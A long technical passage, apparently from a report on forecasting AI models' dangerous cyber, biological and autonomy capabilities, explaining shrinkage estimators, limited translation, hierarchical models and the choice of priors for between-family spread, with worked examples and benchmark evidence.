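The James–Stein theorem guarantees a lower expected total squared error, but the error for an individual case can rise. The textbook chapter demonstrates this with a simulation of ten cases, nine with true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and a tenth with a true value of 4. Over 1,000 runs, shrinkage lowered the average squared error for each of the first nine cases and reduced the total from 10.12 to 8.13, but the tenth case's error rose from 1.08 to 2.04. Efron and Morris calculated that with 18 cases, the expected squared error for one of them can be up to 4.6 times what it would be without shrinkage.

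Efron calls this the Clemente problem. Clemente was one of the three players for whom shrinkage made the forecast worse, though only slightly. Baseball fans knew from earlier seasons that he was an outstanding hitter. In *Rejoinder*, Efron imagines that the 18 averages are cure rates for experimental drugs against a terrible disease. Few people would then want the estimate for the best drug cut from 0.400 to 0.294 to lower the total error.

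A safety forecaster has the same reason to be unhappy. Errors about ordinary models cost little, while an error about an exceptionally capable one could be disastrous. In our invented case, shrinkage gives a lower expected squared error than the family's own average as long as

$$\theta^2 < 2\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = 62$$

which means a true offset of less than 7.9 points in either direction. If offsets follow the bell curve, this covers about 88% of families. But suppose the family's true offset is +15. Its next model then has an even chance of exceeding the threshold of 175. The predecessors would score +15 on average, shrinkage would reduce this to +10.1, and the forecaster would put the chance at only 23%.

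However, a forecaster sees only the average of a family's earlier models, not the family's true offset. Three models can average +15 because the family is exceptional or because those models happened to be good ones. Under our assumptions, families whose predecessors average +15 have a mean true offset of +10.1, so the shrunken estimate is right for them on average. Shrinkage does make forecasts about 5 points too low for families whose true offset is +15. But shrinking is still the better choice because the forecaster knows only the observed average, and unshrunken forecasts for families that average +15 would be about 5 points too high.

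The argument for shrinkage is stronger when the forecaster is looking at a family because its scores are high. Efron illustrates this with a search for genes linked to prostate cancer among 6,033 candidates. The gene with the strongest signal had a score of 5.29, but Efron estimated its true value at 4.11, because the highest of so many scores is probably due partly to luck. If the assumed distribution of true values is correct, this estimate needs no further correction for having selected the highest score. Efron leaves open how far this holds when the distribution is itself estimated.

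The right amount of shrinkage therefore depends on whether very large offsets are as rare as the bell curve implies. With τ = 5, only about one family in 740 would be 15 points or more above the trend. If such families are much more common than that, a high average is more likely to be genuine, and the forecaster should shrink it less. With enough cases, a forecaster can estimate how common they are from the data. Efron's 2023 paper returns to the prostate data, where most genes have no effect and a few have large ones. For a gene with a score of 4, the James–Stein formula gives 0.90, while a method that estimates the shape of the distribution from the data gives 2.56. But Efron sees little hope of learning that much detail from 20 cases or fewer. Forecasters of AI models have far fewer than 6,000 families, so they have to assume a shape.

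### Limiting how far an estimate can move

Efron and Morris proposed a compromise for exceptional cases, which they called limited translation. The forecaster shrinks each estimate as usual, but never moves it more than a set number of standard errors, $D$, from the case's own average. For a positive offset, the rule is

$$\hat\theta = \max\left(w\bar{x},\;\; \bar{x} - D\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

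With $D = 1$, the limit in our invented case is about 3.5 points. Shrinkage moves the observed offset of 8 by only 2.6 points, so the forecast stays at 165.4. The limit takes effect when the observed offset exceeds 10.7. An offset of 15 would shrink to 11.5 instead of 10.1, and an offset of 20 to 16.5 instead of 13.5.

The typical error in estimating the family's average, in points, depends on the true offset:

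| True offset | No shrinkage | Full shrinkage | Limited to one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| 25 | 3.5 | 8.4 | 4.9 |

With full shrinkage, the error keeps growing as families get more unusual, but with the limit it levels off at about 4.9 points. The limit prevents the worst errors if the bell curve is wrong and exceptional families are common. If the bell curve is right, only about 8% of families reach the limit, and the forecaster loses about 2% of the benefit of shrinking. The rule suits a forecaster who doubts the assumed distribution but doesn't have enough data to replace it.

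In the baseball data, Efron and Morris tried a tighter limit of 0.68 standard errors. In theory, this limit cuts the largest possible expected squared error for one player from 4.60 times that of the unshrunken estimate to 1.52 times, while keeping 80% of the reduction in total expected squared error that shrinkage achieves. The forecast for Clemente rose from .290 to .351, close to his actual .346.

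But the rule limits shrinkage for any player whose record looks exceptional, including those who have only been unlucky. Munson started the season at .178 and hit .316 afterwards. Full shrinkage raised his forecast to .244, but the limit lowered it to .218. Munson's forecast had the largest error under every method Efron and Morris tried, and the limit increased that error from 1.08 to 1.49 on their transformed scale. The total squared error also rose, from 5.01 to about 5.8. A looser limit happened to reduce the total to about 4.5, although it also made the forecast for Munson worse.

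For a safety forecaster, the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. Limiting shrinkage sometimes leads to testing a model needlessly early if its family has high scores, or to treating a model as safer than it is if its family has low scores. A cautious forecaster could apply the limit only to positive offsets. The forecasts would then be slightly too high on average, so users would need to know about the adjustment to avoid adding a second safety margin for the same reason.

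### Which other cases are relevant

A shrunken estimate depends on which other cases the forecaster includes, a question raised in the textbook chapter. The forecast for Clemente was too low partly because the other 17 players were mostly weaker hitters. If the other 17 had been stars, the average would have been higher and shrinkage would have lowered his forecast less.

Efron uses brain scans of six children with dyslexia and six without to show how much the choice can matter. Researchers compared the two groups at 15,443 points in the brain. Efron applied a standard procedure that flags points where the groups differ and keeps the expected share of false alarms at or below 10%. As in shrinkage, the result for each point depends partly on the others. Analysing the whole brain together flagged 198 points. Analysing the front and back halves separately flagged 281 in the front and none in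 the back.

Efron doesn't say which analysis is correct. The division into halves was arbitrary, and most of the 281 points came from a single band where scores were generally high. One could also compare each point only with its neighbours, or first subtract the average for that part of the brain. The statistical procedure gives no basis for choosing between these options, and Efron warns against the "reckless optimism" of acting as if we had an unlimited supply of relevant past cases.

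In *Rejoinder*, Efron calls for a theory that would measure how relevant data about a group are to one of its members. Kass (2010), one of the statisticians he was answering, doubts that a general theory is the right approach and would examine indirect evidence within each application. Gelman (2010) is more satisfied with existing methods and reports that hierarchical models can combine different sources of data and weight each appropriately. But someone still has to decide which groups to include in the model.

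A forecaster can partly address this by including known differences between cases in the broad estimate, so that the remaining differences are smaller. Fay and Herriot did this with tax records. In North Dakota, the variance of places' true incomes around the regression's predictions (τ², on a logarithmic scale) was 0.072 when the regression used only county income and 0.020 when it also used tax data. For a place with 200 residents, this lowers the weight on the place's own sample from 0.62 to 0.31, because the broad estimate now uses information specific to the place.

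For AI models, the most obvious known difference is that some developers are ahead of others. The three predecessors in our invented case come from a leading developer. If the forecaster uses the line for leading models, which gives a broad forecast of 170 and an average offset of −2, the same weight of 0.68 produces a combined forecast of 168.6 instead of 165.4. The chance of exceeding 175 rises from 7% to 17%.

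The line for leading models is the better choice here because the forecaster knew before seeing any scores that this was a leading developer, so the family was never exchangeable with all the others. Baseball fans would have compared Clemente with other stars for the same reason. But that line is based on fewer models, so its prediction is less certain, and the spread of leading families around it may not be 5.

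## How far a model's dangerous capabilities depart from its general ability

In our invented case, a between-class spread (τ) of 5 points gave the three predecessors a weight of 0.68. Other values lead to quite different forecasts:

| Between-class spread (τ) | Weight on the predecessors | Forecast | Chance of exceeding 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 160.6 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 162.0 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 165.4 | 7% |
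| 10 | 0.89 | 167.1 | 13% |

If families hardly differ, the forecaster can almost ignore the predecessors and use the trend.

A model family can score above the trend on a cyber test because its models are better at everything or because they are especially good at cyber attacks. Forecasters should separate the two, because general ability is quick to measure. Suppose the three predecessors scored 8 points above the trend on the cyber test, with 6 points due to general ability and 2 specific to cyber. If ordinary benchmarks put the new model's general ability at 166, the forecaster can start from 166 and add some share of the 2 cyber-specific points, which gives a forecast between 166 and 168.

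### Evidence for one dominant factor

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which compare how the same models rank on two benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means there is no relationship. The median across all pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

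With a correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, a model can still be much stronger on one than on another. If scores follow a bell curve, knowing a model's result on one benchmark narrows the likely range of its result on another by only about a third. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a better predictor because it combines many tests. Its median correlation with a single benchmark was 0.90, which narrows the range by more than half, though part of that correlation arises because the index includes those benchmarks. Its lowest correlation with a benchmark was 0.46.

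To find a simpler pattern behind such correlations, principal component analysis treats each model as a point with one coordinate for each benchmark. If models that do well on one benchmark do well on all of them, the points lie close to a line, and a model's position along that line predicts most of its scores. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first.

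In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variance in benchmark scores. All its weights are positive, and the largest are similar in size, so it is close to a plain average of the benchmarks. When Epoch AI compared the other components with those from random data of the same shape, the second was borderline statistically significant and the rest looked like noise. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look more consistent than they are.

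*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used only models with complete scores and found that the first component explained even more of the variance, at 79%. It covered 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting.

### Why data from several years exaggerate the agreement

Scores on different benchmarks can be strongly correlated just because newer models are better at everything. Suppose skill at mathematics and skill at cyber attacks are unrelated among models of the same age, but both rise by 15 points a year. Individual models scatter around each trend with a standard deviation of 8 points. If we collect models released evenly over four years, the correlation between the two skills will be about 0.82. For models released over one year it will be about 0.23, and for models released on the same day it will be zero.

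Epoch AI warns that its correlations between benchmarks depend on the range of models covered. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor in a large set of results for open models was mostly a proxy for size. According to Zhu's summary, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

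Developers rarely publish the size of leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Zhu used factors, which resemble principal components but describe only the variation that benchmarks share. Before the adjustment, the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date predicted about half of the differences between models on that factor. After the adjustment, the first factor's share was 59.6%. The sample was too small to estimate this change precisely, and its 95% interval runs from a 33-point drop to a 5-point rise.

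The adjusted figures are more relevant to forecasters. The broad trend already includes the effect of date, so forecasters need to know how models of about the same age differ. General ability still seems to explain the largest part of that difference, but the unadjusted correlations overstate its role.

### Differences between developers

Epoch AI's second component gives high weights to tests where models act as agents, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores were all Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

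The component is only borderline significant, but the grouping of models by developer matters for τ. Several generations of Claude models share the same strengths and weaknesses, whereas each developer's models would be scattered along the component if departures from general ability were specific to individual models. A family's past offsets can therefore help predict its next model.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one factor dominates. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability controls performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

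In a deep world, cyber and biological skills would rise with general ability even if no one worked on them, so τ would be small. In a contingent world, a skill that few customers pay for could fall behind the trend, and one that a developer worked on could jump ahead of it. In that case, the forecaster would want to know what the developer had trained the model to do.

Epoch AI thinks Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for the contingent world, though such training might improve other skills too. A better test would check whether general ability predicts scores on a very unusual benchmark. But outsiders don't know what data models were trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks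 are unusual.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of open models, also found a mixture of general and specific abilities. It compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models. The one that predicted held-out answers with the smallest average error had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did. This somewhat supports grouping models by developer, but many submissions were modified versions of the same few models, and the 9% also reflects differences in how contributors documented their work.

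### Predicting a withheld benchmark

Zhu's main test is close to what forecasters do. It hides one benchmark and tries to predict models' scores on it from the other eleven. The four targets of most interest were "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that involve using tools. Zhu fitted each method to some of the models and tested it on the rest, with these average results:

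| Information used | Share of variation predicted | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% | 0.74 |
| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 77% | 0.47 |
| Three factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 81% | 0.43 |

Knowing a model's general ability is therefore much better than knowing only its date and scale. Allowing for several kinds of ability reduces the typical error by about another 9%. This improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since the estimated reduction in squared error is 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. However, while the improvement appears with linear methods, which fitted best, it reverses with methods based on decision trees.

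The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so economic skills don't seem to be a special case. The economic benchmarks did not form their own factor under a rule that Zhu fixed in advance. Zhu concludes that a set of benchmarks can contain useful information that a single index misses, even when the usual statistical test does not identify a separate ability.

Predicting a dangerous capability would probably be harder. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still available, and Zhu did not hide all four at once. Someone forecasting the first test of a new kind of attack may have no closely related scores.

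The 23% of variation that the average doesn't predict is also not an estimate of τ, because it includes differences between individual models and noise in the tests as well as the lasting differences between families that belong in τ.

### The Cyber ECI

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes indexes for particular domains. To calculate them, Epoch AI holds each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one domain. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The 5-point difference directly measures how far the model's mathematical ability departs from its general ability.

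The general index includes almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 and fitted a new joint index before estimating capability from the cyber tests alone. Some models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a cyber score but no general one, so we can't calculate the difference between the two for them.

The domain indexes can show a sudden jump by one model, or a model family moving from below average to above average in a domain, but not whether cyber skill has grown faster than general ability over several years, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace. Suppose general ability rises by 10 points in a year, while scores rise from 27% to 73% on a cyber benchmark and from 38% to 62% on a mathematics benchmark. The joint fit gives each model a single capability, so it accounts for the faster rise in cyber scores by giving that benchmark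 a steeper slope (0.2, compared with 0.1 for mathematics). When Epoch AI uses those slopes to convert scores back into capability, both domains show a gain of 10 points.

Comparing long-run growth requires a scale that doesn't come from the scores themselves. Time horizons provide one by using the time people need for each task, an approach Nguyen and Fithian call capability anchoring. The doubling times for cyber and software tasks are comparable as long as equal multiples of human time mean about the same increase in difficulty in both domains.

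Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an earlier version of the cyber index, with about fifteen benchmarks. It put the April version of Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to Epoch AI, the best general scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, Mythos Preview's lead equals about 8 points, with an interval from about 3.5 to 15, and GPT-5.5's equals about 3.5 points.

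In our invented case, τ and σ combine to give cyber offsets a standard deviation of 7.8. If real offsets varied that much, about one model in seven would be at least as far above the trend as Mythos Preview. Yet Mythos Preview stood out from more than a year of earlier models. This suggests that most offsets are smaller than we assumed and that large ones occur occasionally, although one striking model is weak evidence.

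It is also unclear how much of the jump was specific to cyber. Before Epoch AI published a general score for Mythos Preview, Todd wrote that outside observers thought the model was on trend in general ability. If so, nearly all of its 8 points were specific to cyber. But Todd added that Anthropic's own version of the index complicated the comparison.

Even within cybersecurity, a model can be further ahead in one skill than in another. Most of the benchmarks in the June index test whether a model can exploit a weakness, and only one focuses on defence. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering weaknesses in source code, so it looked at the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations. In May 2026 that number was 262% above its 2025 level, but companies had also started spending much more on looking for vulnerabilities. In curl, a heavily checked software library,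 Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting weaknesses, but that its lead in finding them was less certain.

### Biology

The closest equivalent in biology is the Bio Capabilities Index from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks. It combines several biosecurity benchmarks using the same method as the ECI. Scores have clearly risen over successive generations, but SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their safeguards make them refuse risky requests. A forecaster who ignored these refusals would wrongly conclude that the family was falling behind in biology. Offsets for biology therefore need scores from versions without safeguards, or at least a separate count of refusals.

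SecureBio also charts cyber capability against biological capability and expects biology to follow a similar course, but it doesn't give a correlation. If the chart covers several generations of models, it would show a strong relationship even between skills that are unrelated among models of the same age. The same caution applies to *Safetywashing* (2024), which found that models with greater general ability scored worse on safety tests of weaponisation risk.

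Results for models tested side by side are more useful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, all above the human experts, and only one percentage point separated the top five. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that gap is less than half a point of capability. The gap fits the view that leading models with similar general ability differ little in biology. But flawed questions could also keep strong models at about the same score, and knowing how to fix a failed experiment is only one part of making a weapon.

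Total scores can hide differences on the hardest questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks. If two families differ only on those difficult tasks, a benchmark full of easy ones will underestimate τ.

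If each developer tests its own models in its own way, some of the apparent spread between model families will come from differences in test procedures. A working group at NTI (2026), a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, still lists making evaluation results comparable among its tasks.

### Autonomy

General ability predicts time horizons on software tasks well. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found that Anthropic's version of the index accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. A close fit is easier to get when both measures rise with each generation of models. Extending the line to Mythos Preview gave a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. METR could not check this estimate with its tests because their longest task takes people 30 hours.

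Two models released in spring 2025 show a larger departure. Epoch AI gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a general score of 144.6 and o3 a score of 147.1, and their intervals overlap. At roughly 5 points per doubling, o3's time horizon should have been about 1.4 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But tdko, a forum user, reported METR's estimates as 39 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 90 minutes for o3, which is 2.3 times as long. The extra difference equals about 3.6 points on the index. Part of it may be measurement error, and METR tested a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro than the one Epoch AI scored.

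Skills can also differ greatly in level while growing at a similar rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were about 50 times shorter than in other domains, but doubled at a similar rate. A lag that is the same for every model doesn't increase τ, because the forecaster can treat computer use as a harder test. Different growth rates are a bigger problem, because a forecaster who applied the general rate to every skill would be further off each year. METR's estimated doubling times ranged from about 3 months for competition mathematics to about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software.

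Software tasks are also only a stand-in for dangerous kinds of autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed three studies of how well models act on their own, including two from METR. None tested whether skill at programming carries over to weapons engineering or social manipulation. A forecaster who needs τ for those skills has to use a value from software and cyber tests, so they should consider a wide range.

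## Hierarchical models when the spread between classes is unknown

A forecaster who doesn't know τ can estimate it from other model families while also estimating each family's offset. Statisticians do this with a hierarchical model, which has a level for each kind of group. With many families, the scores largely determine the estimate of τ, but with only a few, the forecast depends heavily on what the forecaster assumed about τ beforehand.

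### The levels of the model

Suppose model $i$ comes from developer $d$ and family $f$, and its release date is $t_i$. A hierarchical model with four levels treats its score as

$$y_i = a + b\,t_i + \delta_d + \varphi_f + \varepsilon_i$$

$$\delta_d \sim N(0,\tau_D^2), \qquad \varphi_f \sim N(0,\tau_F^2), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $N(0,\tau_D^2)$ means a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of $\tau_D$. The first two terms, $a + b\,t_i$, are the broad trend for all models. The developer's offset, $\delta_d$, applies to all of that developer's models. The family's offset, $\varphi_f$, is a further adjustment for all models in that family, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the individual model's remaining deviation.

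Every unknown needs a prior. The bell curves for $\delta_d$ and $\varphi_f$ are the priors that pull the estimates for noisy groups toward the level above. A wide prior on $a$ and $b$ has little effect, because a few dozen models are enough to outweigh it. The priors on $\tau_D$, $\tau_F$ and $\sigma$ determine how strong the pull is, and those on $\tau_D$ and $\tau_F$ matter most when there are few groups.

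In our invented case, a between-class spread of 5 could consist of a developer spread of 4 and a family spread of 3, since 4² + 3² = 5². Developers would then account for 64% of the variance between families, so 64% of a family's estimated offset would carry over to the developer's other families. The three predecessors' average of +8 leads to different forecasts depending on how closely the new model is related to them:

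| New model | Forecast | Predictive standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 165.4 | 6.6 | 7% |
| New family, same developer | 163.5 | 7.4 | 6% |
| New developer | 160 | 7.8 | 3% |

One family's results also affect the forecast for another. Suppose the developer has a second family, whose three models averaged +6. This raises the forecast for the first family's next model from 165.4 to 165.8, even though 6 is less than 8, because we would have expected the second family to average only about 3.5. If it had averaged −4, the forecast would fall to 164.1.

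To estimate $\tau_D$ and $\tau_F$ separately, a forecaster needs data on several developers that each have several families. From here on, we combine the two into a single $\tau$.

### Complete, partial and no pooling

A forecaster can treat the families in three ways. With complete pooling, the forecaster sets τ to zero, assuming that all the families are the same. With no pooling, the forecaster estimates each family only from its own models, as if τ were infinite. Partial pooling uses a τ in between, so each family's estimate combines its own scores with those of the others.

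| Method | τ | Forecast | Chance of exceeding 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 0 | 160 | 0.6% |
| Partial pooling | 5 | 165.4 | 7% |
| No pooling | Infinite | 168 | 16% |

Complete pooling leaves out the family's unknown offset, so it gives a much lower chance of exceeding the threshold than the 3% we found for the trend alone. A forecaster who uses the broad trend because they lack close analogues should therefore still allow for differences between families.

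### Exchangeability

Partial pooling assumes that the families are exchangeable, which holds if hiding their names would take no useful information from a forecaster who hasn't seen any scores. Exchangeable families can still have very different true offsets.

Suppose the developer announces that the new model had extra training in computer security. The new model is then no longer exchangeable with its predecessors. The forecaster can add a term for the effect of that training, after which the remaining differences may be exchangeable again. But if no earlier model had such training, the past scores contain no information about the size of the effect, so the forecaster's estimate of it is just the prior. If the prior has a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 5, judgement alone raises the forecast from 165.4 to 170.4 and the chance of exceeding 175 from 7% to 29%.

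### Estimating τ from a handful of families

Suppose the forecaster has data on five other families, with three models each. Their average offsets are +9, +4, 0, −5 and −6, and the family of interest has +8. We still treat σ and the trend line as known.

The average of the six squared offsets is 222/6 = 37. Luck alone would make it about 12, the variance of an average of three models. The remaining 25 is the estimate of τ², so the best estimate of τ is 5, the value we have been using.

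But six families leave τ very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 12.9. At the lower end, the forecast is 161.8 with a 2% chance of exceeding 175, and at the upper end it is 167.5 with a 14% chance. The interval narrows slowly as families are added. If the average squared offset stayed at 37, the intervals would be:

| Families | 95% interval for τ |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 22 |
| 6 | 1.8 to 12.9 |
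| 20 | 3.1 to 8.1 |
| 50 | 3.7 to 6.7 |

Testing more models from the same six families wouldn't narrow the interval for τ much, because each family provides only one example of how far a family can be from the trend. Even if we knew each family's true offset exactly and the estimate of τ was still 5, the interval would run from 3.2 to 11.

With few families, the best-fitting τ can also be exactly zero. This happens whenever the average squared offset is below 12. If the true τ is 5, it happens about 19% of the time with three families and 8% with six. A forecaster who used the best-fitting value without allowing for its uncertainty would then ignore the predecessors completely.

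Real evaluation data have the same problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted a hierarchical model to nine benchmarks that test AI agents. They estimated how much results varied between tasks, models, benchmarks and scaffolds. (A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions.) The spreads are in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

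| Groups | Number | Estimated spread | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,117 | 2.41 | 2.25 to 2.58 |
| Models | 54 | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 |
| Scaffolds | 13 | 0.79 | 0.06 to 1.74 |
| Benchmarks | 9 | 2.45 | 1.39 to 4.21 |

The estimates for models and scaffolds are almost equal, but the interval for scaffolds is about three times as wide. This is partly because there are only 13 scaffolds and partly because testers used 11 of them on just one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a scaffold's effect from the benchmark's.

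### Priors for τ

A fully Bayesian forecaster averages the forecasts over all possible values of τ, weighting each value by its updated probability, instead of choosing one. When the data are consistent with any τ from 2 to 13, the prior strongly affects that average.

For a long time, a common choice was an inverse-gamma prior on τ², because it makes the calculation convenient. Its users often set both of its parameters to a tiny number such as 0.001, hoping to assume as little as possible. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, showed that such priors can cause serious problems. Gelman recommended a uniform prior on τ itself, or a half-t prior when there are few groups. The half-t prior has the form

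$$p(\tau) \propto \left(1+\frac{\tau^2}{\nu s^2}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}, \qquad \tau \ge 0$$

The scale $s$ sets roughly how large a spread the forecaster expects, and $\nu$ sets how quickly the probability of larger spreads falls off. When $\nu$ is very large, the curve becomes a half-normal, the right half of a bell curve, which almost rules out spreads more than three times the scale. When $\nu = 1$, the curve is a half-Cauchy, which leaves more room for very large spreads. With a scale of 5, it gives a 50% chance that τ is above 5 and about a 30% chance that it is above 10.

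Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argued that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default prior. The simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) mostly support the change, since estimates of the spread were less biased with half-t priors in most settings. However, the inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals that generally contained the true value about as often.

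The forecaster must still choose a scale. *3 new priors you can't do without*, a post on Gelman's blog, advises that almost any prior will do with enough groups, but that in practice there won't be enough, so an informative prior is best.

### How much the prior changes the forecast

We can see how much the choice of prior matters by applying several to our invented case. Two of the scales come from evaluation studies. Hardy and colleagues used a half-t prior with $\nu = 3$ and a scale of 2.5 in log-odds. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which describes the UK AI Security Institute's framework, uses half-normal priors with scales of 0.1 in some examples and 0.5 or 1 in others. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a point of capability equals 0.1 in log-odds, so scales of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.5 correspond to 1, 5 and 25 points. Neither group chose its priors for the spread of model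 families around a trend, so the table tests the priors, not the studies.

The case with three families uses our family and the ones at +4 and −6. The case with 50 families assumes the same average squared offset as the case with six. Each entry gives the forecast and the chance of exceeding 175:

| Prior on τ, in points | 3 families | 6 families | 50 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 166.0 (10%) | 165.6 (9%) | 165.4 (8%) |
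| Half-t, scale 25 | 165.8 (9%) | 165.5 (8%) | 165.4 (8%) |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 5 | 164.7 (7%) | 164.9 (7%) | 165.4 (7%) |
| Half-normal, scale 5 | 164.5 (6%) | 164.8 (7%) | 165.4 (7%) |
| Inverse-gamma, 0.001 | 163.5 (5%) | 164.2 (6%) | 165.4 (7%) |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 160.7 (1%) | 161.0 (1%) | 164.1 (5%) |

With 50 families, five of the six priors give the same forecast to within a tenth of a point. The sixth, a half-normal with a scale of 1, nearly rules out the spread that the data suggest, and even 50 families are too few to fully offset the prior's effect. With three families, the forecasts range from 160.7 to 166.0, and the highest chance of exceeding the threshold is about ten times the lowest.

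The inverse-gamma prior causes a less obvious problem because it puts a lot of probability on values of τ close to zero. Under this prior, τ is about as likely to be between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 5 and 10. Three families aren't enough to rule out the small values, so after seeing the data the forecaster would still give τ about a one-in-five chance of being below 0.5. Changing the prior's parameters from 0.001 to 0.000001, which might seem to make it vaguer, lowers the forecast from 163.5 to 162.7.

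The other four priors give forecasts within 1.5 points of one another, even with three families. A forecaster who avoids priors concentrated near zero will therefore usually get a reasonable answer. The estimated chance of exceeding the threshold still ranges from 6% to 10% across these priors, which could matter to a developer.

### Reporting the sensitivity

A forecaster should state the prior in the units of the forecast, so that people who know the models can dispute it. They can judge "we assume that families rarely differ from the trend by more than 2 or 3 points" more easily than "a half-normal with a scale of 0.1". Luettgau and colleagues also recommend a prior predictive check, in which the forecaster simulates data from the priors alone to see whether the data look realistic. The prior is too narrow if hardly any simulated families are as far from the trend as families in similar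 skills have been.

The next step is to repeat the forecast with a narrower and a wider prior and publish all the results. It also helps to find the value of τ at which the conclusion would change. In our invented case, the chance of exceeding 175 is above 5% when τ is above about 3.7. With six families, the probability that τ is that large is 83% under the uniform prior and 70% under the half-Cauchy, but less than 1% under the half-normal with a scale of 1. Readers can then see that the disagreement is about how much families differ, and look for evidence about those differences.

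A single family can matter as much as the prior. Removing the family at +9 lowers the best-fitting τ from 5 to 4.0 and the forecast based on it from 165.4 to 164.6. Removing the family at 0 raises them to 5.7 and 165.8. If one family makes this much difference, the forecaster should check that its scores are comparable with the others', for example that testers put similar effort into elicitation.

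### Pooling across tasks and domains

Most hierarchical models of AI evaluations estimate the abilities of models that someone has already tested. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used one with two levels, tasks and models. If model $i$ answers $Y_{ij}$ of the $N_j$ questions in task $j$ correctly, then

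$$Y_{ij} \sim \text{Binomial}(N_j,\theta_{ij}), \qquad \theta_{ij} \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i,\beta_i)$$

$\theta_{ij}$ is the model's true accuracy on the task. The beta distribution acts like adding $\alpha_i$ correct answers and $\beta_i$ wrong ones, so it most affects tasks with few questions.

They illustrated the benefit with simulated data. Models A and B took three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Their scores were equal on the two long tasks, but B got 115 questions right on the short one and A got 100. B's true accuracy on the short task was 52.5%, compared with 50% for A. An interval from resampling the questions included zero, so it couldn't establish that B was better. The hierarchical model's interval for B's average lead ran from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points.

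However, the priors almost entirely determined the result. They added about 2,000 correct and 2,000 wrong answers to A's results on each task, and about 2,100 and 1,900 to B's, so B led before either model answered a question. If both models had got 100 questions right on the short task, B's estimated lead would have fallen only from 1.3 points to 1.2, and the interval would still have excluded zero.

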